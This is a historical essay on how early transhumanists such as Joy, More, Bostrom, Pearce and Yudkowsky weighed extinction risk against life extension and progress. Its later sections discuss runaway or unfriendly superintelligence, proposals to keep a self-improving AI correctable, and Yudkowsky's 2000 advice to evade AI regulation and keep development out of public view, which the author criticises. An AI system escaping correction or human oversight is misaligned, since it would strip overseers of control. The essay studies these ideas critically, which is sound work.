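Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He became alarmed in 1998, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people gain near immortality by merging with machines. In his Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy called for relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing technologies judged too dangerous.

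1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but one replicator can become many.
2. Misusing them will not take rare materials or large plants, as nuclear weapons did. Knowledge will be enough, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe.
3. Companies will go on developing them, because each small step is sensible and profitable.
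4. Defences will not work in time. Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, and shields against the other technologies would be about as dangerous as the threats. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the rest.
5. The risk of extinction is too high to accept. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

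Joy concluded that the only realistic course was to limit certain technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedents the United States' unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. He admitted that policing commercial research would be much harder and would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

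Joy's argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a good defence would remove the need for relinquishment, but he argued for that premise rather briefly. He showed that a shield could go wrong, which Drexler's readers might have accepted, but not that every shield would be worse than none. His precedent is also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

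Joy wrote that people should not pursue near immortality "without considering the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". He directly compared the cure for ageing with the danger to humanity and put survival first, but he was writing as a critic of the transhumanists. The Extropian Principles contain no such comparison.

Joy admitted that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had given him "a sense of calm" in the 1980s, because with abundance on its way he no longer felt pressed to solve so many problems in the present. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, even though he had spoken at the 1989 Foresight conference about the need to worry over ethics. If Joy could forget so much of that section, other people's later impressions of what the early enthusiasts cared about may be unreliable too.

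### First reactions on the list

Joy's essay reached the mailing list in March 2000. One subscriber, M. E. Smith, expected many members to disagree with it, because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented".

An unnamed member replied on 13 March, in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), that this conflated two things. Extropians would not support a world of grey goo, or a biotechnology mistake that killed everyone. But they accepted that people might change a great deal in the coming century and perhaps stop being biological. Some went further, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* was on More's reading list. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and did not mind if they replaced us. The member had some sympathy for Moravec and suspected that the wish to resist such machines was only "mindless genetic programming".

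A member called John, quoted by More, thought most of Joy's essay was "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was mainly surprised that someone of Joy's standing had written it. Ken Clements, in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), found it well written and expected it to be a watershed, because Joy was telling the public that these technologies were real. But he objected that Joy had missed the big picture, since species come and go and humans would have to modify themselves to have a future in space. He also expected AI to start organising itself somewhere, whether or not anyone intended it to.

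We can't tell how common any of these views was from four people's messages over about two days. Neither Clements nor the unnamed member discussed war, so their messages aren't evidence of how the list dealt with it.

They do reveal an attitude that is easy to confuse with neglect. Someone who is content for machines to succeed us denies that human extinction would be a disaster, as long as the right kind of mind follows. That is different from overlooking extinction or putting it off until later. Bostrom's later definition leaves some room for this view, because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings. But the view depends on whether the successors are worth having, and the people they replace might reasonably want a say in that.

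### More's reply

More published his answer in May 2000 as *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, and the Extropy Institute issued a press release about it. This was the organisation's public position, unlike the messages on the list. He argued that relinquishment could not work and that even attempting it would be wrong.

More argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, commercial and military benefits. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Like Drexler, he expected less careful people to continue the research if responsible people gave it up. He therefore thought it "imperative to accelerate the development of advanced technologies in open societies", so that those societies would have defences against accidents and attacks from elsewhere.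 He wanted work on protection against hostile nanomachines and engineered germs, and on ways of limiting a runaway superintelligent AI.

Max More was willing to give up particular designs where a safer one existed. Drexler, for example, had recommended nanomachines that stop working without some uncommon ingredient. But More doubted that everyone would observe even these limits, and he saw this as another reason for haste.

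This is a clear case of recommending speed for the sake of safety, but speed alone may not provide it. Suppose a weapon would arrive in twenty years and the defence against it in twenty-five. If all research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives in ten years and the defence in twelve and a half. People are exposed for two and a half years instead of five, but the weapon still comes first and there is less time to prepare. For the defence to come first, work on it has to speed up more than work on the weapon. More did ask for a focus on protection, though he also wanted to speed up the technologies that made it necessary. Open societies also tend to publish their research, so some of it would help the people More was worried about.

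More began his moral argument with the billions of people suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and said Joy would leave them to suffer. He said that he too worried about human extinction, and that he saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity".

The phrase draws attention to these deaths as if they were a sudden disaster, and More was right that the loss is enormous. But it obscures the fact that when people die one by one, others are left to keep looking for a cure.

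Near the end, More wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the best choice for people who value knowledge and progress. This may be the closest the Extropians came in print during these years to placing survival below another goal. But More did not propose leaving extinction until other problems were solved. He wanted work on defences at once. He also believed that relinquishment would make disaster more likely, so in practice he never had to choose between survival and progress, as a reader who shared his values but not his confidence about the facts would have had to.

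### Friendly machines and the Proactionary Principle

In his reply, More conceded that runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology. He insisted that transhumanists had already addressed the problem of an "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and agreed that they had to continue. He suggested that people absorb each advance in computing into their bodies and organisations as it came, so that humans and machines never became opposed camps. This could help if AI improves gradually, but would help much less if one system advanced too quickly for anyone to merge with it.

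In June 2001 Anders Sandberg gave a talk called "Friendly Superintelligence" at Extro-5, the fifth of More's conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger member of the list, was already writing about how to build a friendly superintelligence. The Extropians had the subject on the programme of an official event several months before Bostrom's paper on existential risk came out, but a year after Joy had made the danger hard for them to ignore.

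In 2004 More turned his answer to Joy into a general rule, the Proactionary Principle. He proposed it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its stricter forms holds back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. More started from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argued that anyone who wanted to restrict a technology should judge its risks by the available science rather than public alarm, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

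In principle, this allows very strict limits on anything that might cause extinction, because the harm would be so large that even a small probability could justify them. But Drexler's replicators did not exist, so there were no accidents from which to estimate that probability. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the person urging restraint will tend to let such a technology go ahead, and the evidence from a first accident might come too late for anyone to use.

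## Ageing, poverty and survival in the World Transhumanist Association's documents

In 1998 Max More signed the Transhumanist Declaration, which mentioned human extinction, although the version of the Extropian Principles he published that year did not. The Declaration came from a new organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, whose members revised it for about a decade and also wrote a long FAQ. We can use these documents to compare what transhumanists agreed to write about survival, ageing, suffering and poverty before and after Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk.

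### Why Bostrom and Pearce founded the association

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, and David Pearce, a British philosopher who published mostly on his own websites, founded the association in 1998 as an umbrella for transhumanist groups. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) gives its purposes as publicising transhumanist ideas and seeking academic acceptance for them. In his later history of the movement, Bostrom added that the founders wanted to include people of every political view and to avoid the cultishness that critics had complained of in earlier groups, presumably including the Extropians.

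The two founders were close enough for Bostrom to keep his home page on Pearce's website, but they had different interests. Bostrom wanted to know what was going to happen. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he had proposed a kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, because rapid technological change made many factual questions about the future urgent. Pearce already aimed to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel it.

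### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

Pearce set out this goal in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995. He argued that animals can suffer because suffering helped their ancestors' genes to spread, and that this is no reason to keep suffering once people can rewrite the genes. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *David Pearce* summarises his proposal as replacing motives based on suffering with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss".

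Pearce uses the gradients to answer the objection that pain makes people take their hands off hot stoves, and that someone who felt perfectly happy whatever happened would have no reason to move. He argues that the difference between better and worse feelings can guide behaviour wherever the scale begins. On an invented scale, a person whose moods run from 5 to 15 could learn as much from them as a person whose moods run from −5 to 5, without ever feeling bad. This may well be right about ordinary choices, but it is less clear that a drop from wonderful to merely pleasant would make someone leave a burning house in time.

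In *The Pinprick Argument*, a BLTC Research essay signed with his initials in 2005, Pearce later described how the change might happen. He expected neuroscientists to find the brain's final pathway for pleasure within a few years, which would lead to safe mood drugs with lasting effects. Parents would choose genes that gave their children a happier temperament. Meat grown in vats would become cheaper than meat from animals, and factory farming would collapse. None of this requires many people to share his ethics, since parents could choose such genes simply because they want a cheerful child.

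### What an ethic centred on suffering implies about extinction

Pearce is a negative utilitarian. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is what matters, and in the strict version no amount of happiness can make up for it. A world without life has no suffering, so negative utilitarians would seem to have a reason to destroy this one. The philosopher Simon Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument and traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who used it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view, and to R. N. Smart, who put it into English in 1958.

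Pearce conceded that if somebody could destroy the world painlessly, a negative utilitarian would have to accept it. But he denied that this could ever be practical advice. Nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life without causing pain, since even contemplating it distresses people. He also thought hardly anybody would agree to it, guessing that at most a few thousand people accept the label "negative utilitarian". A plan that causes suffering and is certain to fail is bad by the negative utilitarian's own standard. Pearce concluded that a negative utilitarian ought to argue against it, support other people's efforts to increase happiness, and work towards abolishing suffering through biotechnology.

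He also pointed out that ordinary utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, have a version of the same problem. If the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one extra pinprick would make the total negative, and anyone who could end the world would then be obliged to.

This is a decent answer to anyone who fears that negative utilitarians are dangerous, but a reason not to cause extinction isn't necessarily a reason to spend money on preventing it. Negative utilitarians do have one reason to prevent human extinction. Pearce thought an advanced civilisation could end the suffering of wild animals too, and if people died out while other animals survived, nobody would be left to do this. That reason doesn't apply if the disaster also kills the animals. Apart from the suffering involved in the deaths themselves, a strict negative utilitarian should therefore consider a virus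 that kills only people worse than replicators that sterilise the planet, while most of us would think the opposite.

Pearce did not face this choice, because he thought extinction was very unlikely. He expected humans or their posthuman descendants to colonise the solar system soon. He wrote that asteroids, pandemics, bioterrorism or nuclear war might cause immense loss of life, but "they will not kill everyone". He gave little argument for this, and his list leaves out self-replicating machines and hostile AI, which might follow colonists into space.

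Pearce comes closer than Ettinger or More to putting suffering ahead of survival. But he wrote the essay three years after Bostrom's paper on existential risk, and he did not propose abolishing suffering first and then turning to survival. He thought humanity would survive anyway, which would be one good reason to leave the risk alone if it were true. The weak point in his position is therefore his estimate of the risk.

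### The Declaration in 1998 and 2009

In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list on 8 April, Bostrom (1998) said the association had a text that "will have to do for now". Twenty-two people, including More, his co-editor Tom Morrow, Pearce and Bostrom, drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998). The association later renamed itself Humanity+, and its board adopted a rewritten Declaration in March 2009. The clauses of the two versions correspond roughly as follows.

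| Subject | 1998 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What technology may change | Clause 1: technology will radically change humanity; people may be able to redesign ageing, the limits of minds, unchosen psychology, suffering and confinement to Earth | Clause 1: technology stands to affect humanity profoundly; people may overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth |
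| Hopes | No separate clause | Clause 2: most of humanity's potential is still unrealised, and some possible futures are wonderful |
| Dangers | Clause 5: it would be tragic to lose the benefits through technophobia and needless bans, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies | Clause 3: humanity faces serious risks, especially from misuse of new technologies; some realistic scenarios lose most or all of what we value |
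| Research and debate | Clauses 2 and 6: research on long-term consequences, forums for debate, and a society able to carry out responsible decisions | Clause 4: much the same, plus deliberation on how to reduce risks and speed up benefits |
| Bans | Clause 3: openness to technology gives people a better chance than prohibition | No counterpart |
| Priorities | No counterpart | Clause 5: reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving foresight and wisdom |
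| Policy | Clause 5: planners must allow for dramatic technological progress | Clause 6: policymakers should take opportunities and risks seriously, respect rights, and consider future generations |
| Personal choice | Clause 4: a moral right to use technology to extend one's capacities | Clause 8: wide personal choice, including life extension and cryonics |
| Whose well-being counts | Clause 7: all sentient beings; no support for any party | Clause 7: all sentient beings |

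The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration says it would be tragic if technophobia and bans kept people from the benefits of technology, and also tragic if advanced technology ended intelligent life. It does not rank the two outcomes, although only a ban could be reversed. All 22 authors had therefore signed a warning that advanced technology might end intelligent life two years before Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and four years before Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" appeared.

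The 2009 Declaration drops the warnings about technophobia and bans and gives the dangers a separate clause. Its new fifth clause is the first in either version to name priorities. The drafters listed existential risks first, but they asked for all the items to be "pursued as urgent priorities, and heavily funded", and did not say which should give way if there was too little money for all of them. Neither version ranks existential risk below life extension and the relief of suffering, and the fairest reading of the 2009 version is that it ranks them equally, since coming first in a list is weak evidence of rank.

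### What the FAQ's authors said about extinction

The FAQ began on the Extropians' mailing list. On 11 July 1998, Bostrom (1998) posted *Let's work on the FAQ!*, which contained 28 questions and objections he had collected. One objection was that people would use the new technologies in war, which "may cause our extinction". Three days later, in *FAQ: General questions*, Bostrom (1998) added several topics, including dangers and superintelligence, at the suggestion of a member called Michael Nielsen.

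Members then drafted the answers together. A message of 26 July, *Re: FAQ: SOCIETY AND POLITICS* (1998), contains part of Bostrom's suggestion on war. He asked whether people and their leaders could enforce agreements against hostile military uses, or at least delay those uses until effective defences existed, and answered, "Nobody knows, but our survival might depend on it." The subscriber who replied agreed that nobody knew, but suspected that nation states would be relatively powerless by then. Kathryn Aegis, who helped to edit the FAQ, had offered her own answer a day earlier, which began by saying that transhumanists were concerned with the development of people as well as machines.

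In *The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom (1999) announced the first full edition of the FAQ, more than 15,000 words long, on 20 February 1999. The association adopted the FAQ in 2001, according to the document history in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Transhumanist FAQ*. Bostrom's version 2.1 followed in 2003.

In the 2003 edition, the question about extinction covers technology in general, not only war. Bostrom answered that technology could cause extinction, and that the risks therefore urgently needed to be analysed before they arrived. He named destructive nanotechnology, engineered germs, badly designed or malicious superintelligence, nuclear war and "something unknown". He thought simple safeguards could make an accidental release of self-replicating nanomachines very improbable, and worried more about people building them as weapons. He thought it too optimistic to put the total chance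 of an existential disaster below 20%.

Bostrom also noted that self-interest leads people to leave the work of reducing existential risks to others, and concluded that transhumanists "recognize a moral duty" to promote it. Asked elsewhere in the FAQ what happens if transhumanism doesn't work, he replied that most setbacks would be partial, since people who cannot cure every disease can still cure many, but that an existential disaster would be a complete failure. He therefore called efforts to reduce existential risks "a top priority".

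Bostrom wrote "a" rather than "the", and he gave similar status to life extension and cryonics, which the same document calls "high on the transhumanist list of priorities". His list of what readers could do to improve their own chances of becoming posthuman begins with healthy living and cryonics, and mentions existential risk only at the end of the fourth item.

### Haste and caution in the same document

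In the FAQ, Bostrom also argued strongly for "maximal speed" in at least some fields. About 150,000 people die every day, so he calculated that delaying life extension by a week would lead to a million deaths. In another answer, he wanted to slow down harmful technologies until protective ones were ready. The two answers are consistent if the medicine and the weapons come from separate research, but machines that can repair cells would probably have a lot in common with machines that can destroy them.

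Where ending ageing sooner conflicts with reducing existential risk, the FAQ's figures allow a rough comparison, which Bostrom did not make there. A year's delay in ending ageing would lead to about 55 million deaths, slightly under 1% of the six billion or so people then alive. If the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying in a disaster from 20% to 19%, it would save about 60 million people on average, so it would be worth it even for someone who cared only about people already living. This comparison overstates the benefit of life extension in one respect, since no treatment for ageing would prevent all 150,000 deaths a day.

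### Helping the poor first

One of the 28 items from July 1998 is the question of whether transhumanists should "concentrate on current problems", such as the condition of the poor and international conflicts, instead of putting effort into the far future. This comes close to the problems-first ordering, but members included it as an objection they expected from other people, and they wrote an answer to it. In that month's draft, Bostrom gave the answer as "We should do both" and credited it, with a question mark, to a member called Kluytmans.

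Bostrom kept that sentence in 2003 and added that attending only to current problems would leave people unprepared for new ones. He also thought that work on either kind of problem often helps with the other. For instance, a peaceful and cooperative world would have a better chance of controlling dangerous technologies and could spend some of its military budget on the poor. He hoped, as Ettinger had argued, that longer lives would make people care more about long-term consequences.

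"We should do both" does not help someone who has only one career or one donation to give. Bostrom addressed that person a few paragraphs later. He wrote that "an argument can be made" for transhumanist work as the most efficient way of improving the world, because humanity's entire future may depend on how people handle the coming technologies and because so few people were working on the problem. He included the whole transhumanist project in this, life extension as well as safety. Even so, it is an argument for giving the future priority over present poverty, at least for the next person deciding where to help.

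### Global security in "Transhumanist Values"

Bostrom set out a clearer ranking under his own name in *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005). The core value was the opportunity to explore ways of living that only posthumans could reach. He listed three basic conditions for realising it: global security, technological progress and wide access. Further values followed from these, including saving lives through research on ageing.

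Bostrom called global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the project. If humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its ability to develop, nobody will explore anything. Ettinger had also treated the survival of civilisation as a condition of his plans, but he left others to secure it. Bostrom made it part of the project and recommended international cooperation, measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, better surveillance, and more study of the risks.

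The ranking is less strict than it sounds. Bostrom wrote that people must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost", which would rule out any technology with even a tiny chance of causing one. But he had just described the goal as exploring the posthuman realm without "unacceptable" existential risks, so presumably some risks are acceptable. He also wanted the benefits to arrive as soon as possible, preferably within the lifetimes of people already alive, and called anti-ageing medicine "a key transhumanist priority". He did not say how much extra risk he would accept to reach those people in time.

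### One author or a changing movement?

Bostrom seems to have been responsible for most of the change in how the association ranked existential risk, though other members were already worried about extinction. The 1998 Declaration, which had 22 authors, and the mailing-list discussion that July are evidence of this wider concern. Bostrom organised the discussion, but he collected the questions from other people, and several of them helped answer the one about extinction. More and Morrow also signed the Declaration, so this was not a disagreement between the association and the Extropians.

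After 2001, Bostrom gave the danger a name, argued that it differed in kind from other dangers, assigned it a probability and claimed that it should take priority. His 2003 answer refers readers to his 2002 paper for a fuller account. The history in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy also credits him with adding "substantial information about future scenarios" to the FAQ. The term "existential risks" then entered the 2009 Declaration, which Humanity+ has always treated as a collective text. More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted a later version in *The Transhumanist Reader* and gave its author as "Various".

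Close to a hundred people helped Bostrom with the FAQ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about friendly superintelligence, helped edit the whole 2003 edition, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute commented on it. People who were particularly worried about dangerous technology may have influenced the document out of proportion to their numbers in the membership. It is hard to tell whether ordinary members changed their minds or let a few energetic people write the text.

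Alternatively, the association may have discussed extinction to make itself respectable. When Bostrom announced the 1999 edition, he said that transhumanism would grow to the extent that it acknowledged genuine problems, and that conceding a good point would leave its supporters "one vulnerable spot less" in later debates. This may explain why the association included the question. It does not explain the 2003 answer very well, since someone who only wanted to reassure critics would hardly have told them that the chance of disaster was at least 20%.

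## Hurrying superintelligence as a way to safety, 1996 to 2003

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped Bostrom edit the 2003 FAQ, had spent much of the previous seven years arguing that people should build a superintelligent AI as quickly as possible. In 1996 he assumed that such an AI would be good. By 1999 his main reason for hurrying was that humanity would probably destroy itself with nanotechnology if it waited. He later came to think that an AI built in a hurry was the most likely cause of disaster, and he is now one of the best-known people to hold that view.

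### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. The Singularity is a predicted period of extremely rapid change driven by greater-than-human intelligence. He had found the idea in a library copy of *True Names* by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. When Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the Extropians' mailing list in *Sites*, he gave its "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

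In a revised version of the essay, which was still online in 2001, Yudkowsky complained of hunger, disease, old age and about 150,000 deaths a day, and wrote that people could end all of it. This passage may not have been in the 1996 original. On that view, more people die with every day of delay, as Bostrom later argued about life extension in the FAQ. But Yudkowsky did not propose putting off existential risk until these problems were solved, because he expected a single invention to deal with everything.

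This depended on the invention being benevolent. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a list message of December 1996, Yudkowsky explained why he thought it would be. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone might cross a room to get a tissue, for example, and want the tissue to stop an itch. A mind far more intelligent than ours would ask what justified each of its goals until it reached one that justified itself. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the answer should depend on who was asking. Until the mind found the answer, its provisional goal would be to look for it. He therefore concluded that "the Powers", his name for superintelligent beings, "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

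He also considered the possibility that human lives have no objective meaning. In that case, he wrote, he did not care, ethically speaking, "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

Both halves of this argument are weak. A machine will question its goals only if something in its design leads it to, and even a machine that discovered a moral truth might not act on it. As for the second half, someone who doubts that life has an objective meaning can still object to being killed. But the argument explains why Yudkowsky was not working on safety in 1996. He thought built-in rules, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, might conflict with the machine's own moral reasoning and backfire badly, so he considered such work worse than useless.

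### The race with nanotechnology

By 1999 Yudkowsky had a second reason for haste. In a message to the Extropians' list that year, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, reprints the message and restates the 30% as at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology, though Yudkowsky gave no separate figure for nanotechnology.

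In the same message he wrote that, as an altruist, he did not care "whether the Singularity is now or in ten thousand years". Someone hurrying because of 150,000 deaths a day would care about a delay of ten thousand years. So by 1999, at least, he wanted speed because each extra year gave humanity another chance to wipe itself out, not because of the daily deaths.

Yudkowsky (2000) worked this out at length in *The Plan to Singularity*. He defined success as the existence of at least one being with greater than human intelligence and enough power to prevent catastrophe. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. He organised the whole plan around avoiding what Bostrom would call an existential disaster in his paper two years later.

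To work out which technology would come first, Yudkowsky estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at the current rate and nobody intervened. He had put even odds on nanotechnology arriving by 2012, but moved the date to 2010 or earlier after some laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020 and the ability to copy human minds into computers in 2040, about ten and thirty years after nanotechnology. He thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a deliberate effort might bring it forward to 2010 or, better, 2005. He did not think any effort could bring mind copying forward by thirty years.

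Like Drexler, he was more afraid of deliberate use than of accidents. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He thought the mere prospect of such weapons might start a nuclear war. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that made war between the superpowers unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He admitted that he could not say what stages the technology would go through or how governments would react, so he had little basis for a deadline of 2005.

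In this plan, AI does the job that Drexler gave to active shields, and people would have to trust it just as much. It also has to become powerful quickly. Yudkowsky had argued in *Re: Zones of Thought*, in November 1996, that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones, so the process would not stop at an intermediate level. Robin Hanson replied in the same thread that this depends on how fast the task gets harder. If each improvement is much more difficult than the last, smarter beings may take longer to make the next one than their predecessors did. An AI that reached human level in 2009 and then improved slowly would not have been much help against weapons arriving in 2010.

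### What Yudkowsky put first

Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence. In that case, he wanted survival stations ready, probably in space and out of the line of fire, where a small population could live and reproduce indefinitely. Designers could start at once, to shorten the time between nanotechnology's invention and the launch. But he thought it would be even more effective to design an AI, without running it, that could make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide.

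He was less worried about nuclear war, which he thought would probably set civilisation back by ten to fifty years and not end it. He suggested storing what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive such a war, perhaps in Australia, so that the survivors would do better in the next race.

In a document published at the start of 2000, Yudkowsky discussed the survival stations and wrote that the first priority must be to preserve the human species and that the survival of individuals, himself included, "must be secondary". He added that the two aims were unlikely to conflict directly, and that he was talking about where a project should put its resources. Even with these qualifications, this is the reverse of the problems-first ordering, and it came from a transhumanist who longed for the end of death.

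Because of this priority, he wrote that people could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got. He argued, for instance, that someone who wanted the first superintelligence to be an enhanced human rather than an AI should not sabotage AI research, because the fighting would delay both and make a war fought with nanotechnology more likely.

Yudkowsky was impatient with the public and governments too. His ideal path included rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and companies that would rent out supercomputers without asking too many questions. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI development or, if that failed, to evade it, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. Elsewhere, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, he predicted that the world would be "a madhouse" if the transition took place in public and lasted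 long enough for people to notice (Yudkowsky, 2000). He may have been right about the panic, but a team that hides its work from people who might object also loses the chance to hear from anyone who has spotted a mistake.

### How much extra risk is haste worth?

In an appendix to his plan, Yudkowsky proposed comparing actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action leaves a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while another lowers these chances to 20% and 45%.

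Which action is better depends on the value of the remaining futures, where neither the Singularity nor war has happened yet. If the Singularity has a value of 1, war has a value of 0, and a world that is still waiting has a value of $x$, the first action is worth $0.5 + 0.2x$ and the second $0.45 + 0.35x$. The second is therefore better whenever $x$ is more than a third, so Yudkowsky's method does not always favour speed. If a world that is still waiting has a better than one in three chance of reaching the Singularity in the end, people should accept a lower chance of an early Singularity in return for a lower chance of war.

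A simple model brings out what his case for speed needed. Let $n$ be the yearly risk that nanotechnology destroys humanity, $T$ the number of years until superintelligent AI arrives, and $a$ the chance that the AI itself goes fatally wrong. Assume that an AI that goes well ends the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity's chance of survival is then

$$S = (1-n)^T \times (1-a).$$

With invented values of 2% for $n$ and 20% for $a$, a wait of twenty years gives a survival chance of about 53%. Cutting the wait to ten years raises it to about 65%, provided that $a$ stays at 20%. If hurrying makes the AI more dangerous, the gain shrinks, and it disappears when $a$ reaches about 35%:

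$$0.98^{10} \times (1-0.346) \approx 0.98^{20} \times (1-0.20) \approx 0.534.$$

The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the wait is. In the table, $a$ stays at 20% for the patient project, and hurrying again saves ten years out of twenty.

| Yearly risk from nanotechnology | Chance of getting through twenty years of waiting | Hurrying helps only if the risk from AI stays below |
|---|---|---|
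| 0.2% | 96% | 22% |
| 2% | 67% | 35% |
| 6% | 29% | 57% |

The figures in the last row are about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 1999. Someone who believed them could reasonably accept an AI project that was more likely than not to kill everyone, if the only alternative was a careful project that took ten years longer. The satirical post mocks people who multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, which doesn't describe Yudkowsky well. He thought disaster was more likely than survival, and he didn't need vast numbers to justify his haste.

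But whether $a$ depends on speed matters more in the model. If it doesn't, hurrying always improves the odds, even when $a$ is 90%, because $(1-a)$ is the same on both sides of the comparison. Yudkowsky could therefore favour hurrying without believing that AI was safe, as long as he believed that waiting would not make it safer. He did believe this in 1996, because he expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out ethics for itself. With $n$ at 2% and $a$ at 20%, an extra year of preparation improves the odds only if it lowers $a$ by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

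The model leaves out other ways of reducing the danger. Halving the yearly risk from 2% to 1% over a twenty-year wait gives about an 82% chance of surviving until the AI is built. Halving the wait gives the same chance, but it means rushing the work. Treaties or active shields might have lowered the risk, but Yudkowsky advised his supporters not to get drawn into politics. The danger might also have started late. If nobody could build the weapons before 2010, finishing the AI in 2005 rather than 2009 would have given no extra protection from them, and its designers could have spent those four years checking it. Yudkowsky preferred 2005 because he wasn't sure of the deadline. That was reasonable, but the same uncertainty meant the designers might have had time for those checks.

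Speeding up AI might also have sped up nanotechnology, because better software helps people design molecular machines. His original plan was to give away the basic AI software and let an industry grow up around it, which would have helped every other AI project, including the careless ones.

Bostrom agreed with part of the argument. In his 2002 paper he wrote that superintelligence should preferably come before nanotechnology, because it would shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and adequate defences, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity has to face the risk from superintelligence in either order, but it can avoid some of the risk from nanotechnology if superintelligence comes first. This is a reason to develop superintelligence first but not necessarily to hurry it, since slowing nanotechnology down could produce the same order.

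The war did not come by 2015, and nobody has yet built a replicator of the kind that Drexler described. Survival alone is weak evidence that the risk was low, because anyone looking back must have survived, whatever the odds were. The absence of the weapons is better evidence, because people could easily have lived to see them built. The risk from nanotechnology in those years was apparently close to zero. If so, a successful crash programme would have made people almost no safer, while adding whatever risk came from hurrying the AI. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2000, when Drexler had recently predicted nanotechnology for 2015.

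### The Singularity Institute and the reversal

Yudkowsky got his institution in July 2000, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded. It originally aimed to build a superintelligent AI, and its staff hoped to do so soon. In an introduction on its website that October, which the satirical post also quotes, the institute guessed that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

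The introduction also addressed whether beings more intelligent than humans would be friendly to humanity. The answer was yes "with respect to our proposed AI design", and "if we didn't believe that, the Singularity Institute would not exist". In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected all such beings to be ethical, but this claim covered a particular design and left open whether other designs would be friendly.

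In 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical proposal for an AI that would stay friendly as it rewrote itself. He wanted the AI to treat its goals as an imperfect record of what its programmers had meant, so that it would have a reason to accept corrections. He also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that suddenly got much better at improving itself would pause while its programmers caught up. Five years earlier he had thought built-in rules might do more harm than good. By the summer of 2001 he believed that $a$ depended on what the designers did beforehand, and, at least within the project, he was willing to move more slowly to lower $a$.

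Another change from these years was probably not made out of caution, though it looks that way. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky said that the institute no longer planned to publish its software openly or start an AI industry, and would use a private research team instead. His stated reason was that a better understanding of self-improving AI might make the work cheaper. He did not mention the danger of giving the software to everyone, and he kept the old strategy as a fallback.

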